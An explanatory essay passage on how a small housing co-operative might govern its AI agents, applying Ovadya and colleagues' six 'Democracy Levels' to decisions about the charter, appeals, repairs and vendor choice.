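Most small groups would probably do better to combine a shared agent with personal ones. The shared agent places the orders, so there is one budget and one log. Members can use their own agents to read the charter and log and draft appeals. A member's agent might detect that repairs to her flat have come last five times in a row, a pattern she would struggle to find among 300 requests. Members with better agents would still be better protected, so the co-operative could pay for an agent from a different vendor that anyone may use to check the shared one.

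### Binding power or consultation

An organisation can ask its members about everything and still let its leaders decide. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose six "Democracy Levels" to show how much power over a kind of decision has passed from a "unilateral authority", which can act alone, to a democratic process. They developed the levels for AI companies and regulators, but a rule about whether the co-operative's agent may read the group chat illustrates them too:

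- **L0:** The board makes the rule alone.
- **L1:** The board asks for members' views when it likes and interprets them as it likes.
- **L2:** The members write a finished rule, which applies unless the board amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **L3:** The members' rule is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the question they were asked.
- **L4:** Certain events, such as a new model, automatically trigger a binding vote.
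- **L5:** The members also control when and how such votes take place, through a system of checks and balances.

One organisation can be at several levels at once. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its binding rulings on individual posts and at L1 for its non-binding advice on policy. They add that the board wasn't designed to be representative, so a high level alone doesn't make a decision democratic. Anthropic reached about L1 when it asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for a model, because it hadn't committed in advance to a way of accepting or rejecting the results.

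The invented co-operative's rules give a mixed picture:

| Decision | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the charter | L5 on paper | Any member can propose a change, the vote is binding, and members can change the voting rules themselves |
| Deciding an appeal | L4 | Any appeal triggers a binding decision by three members drawn by lot |
| The year's repair priorities | L1 | Members vote on a list, but no clause obliges the board to follow it when it votes on each large repair |
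| A single large repair | L0 | The board decides |
| Changing vendor | L0 | The board has to tell the members but not to ask them |

The members therefore have binding power over the rules but are only consulted about the largest part of the spending. The two L0 ratings understate their power, because they elect the board and can replace it. However, an election comes too late to stop a vendor from receiving the members' records.

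Ovadya and colleagues leave open which decisions should be democratic, but they think the case is stronger when a decision affects people outside the authority, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort and expense of a democratic process. A change of vendor meets these conditions better than a single roof repair, since every member who needs a plumber has to deal with the new agent. The co-operative could move the vendor decision to L2 by letting the members choose between two vendors and allowing four board members to veto the choice if it breaches security or cost limits published beforehand. A clause requiring the board to follow the priority list unless a repair becomes urgent would move the repair decision up too.

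A higher level isn't always better, because it can bind an organisation to a poor process. Ovadya and colleagues warn against this and list qualities to check first, including whether participants are representative and informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation. If only nine members vote on the vendor after reading a summary from the current vendor's agent, the board should probably keep its veto.

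They also ask whether an authority can bind itself, both technically and legally. If the co-operative's manager leaves the old charter running after the members vote to change it, their L5 decision has no more force than advice. The charter could require each amendment to be installed within three days, and have the payment software block the agent's orders if no board member has confirmed the new text by then.
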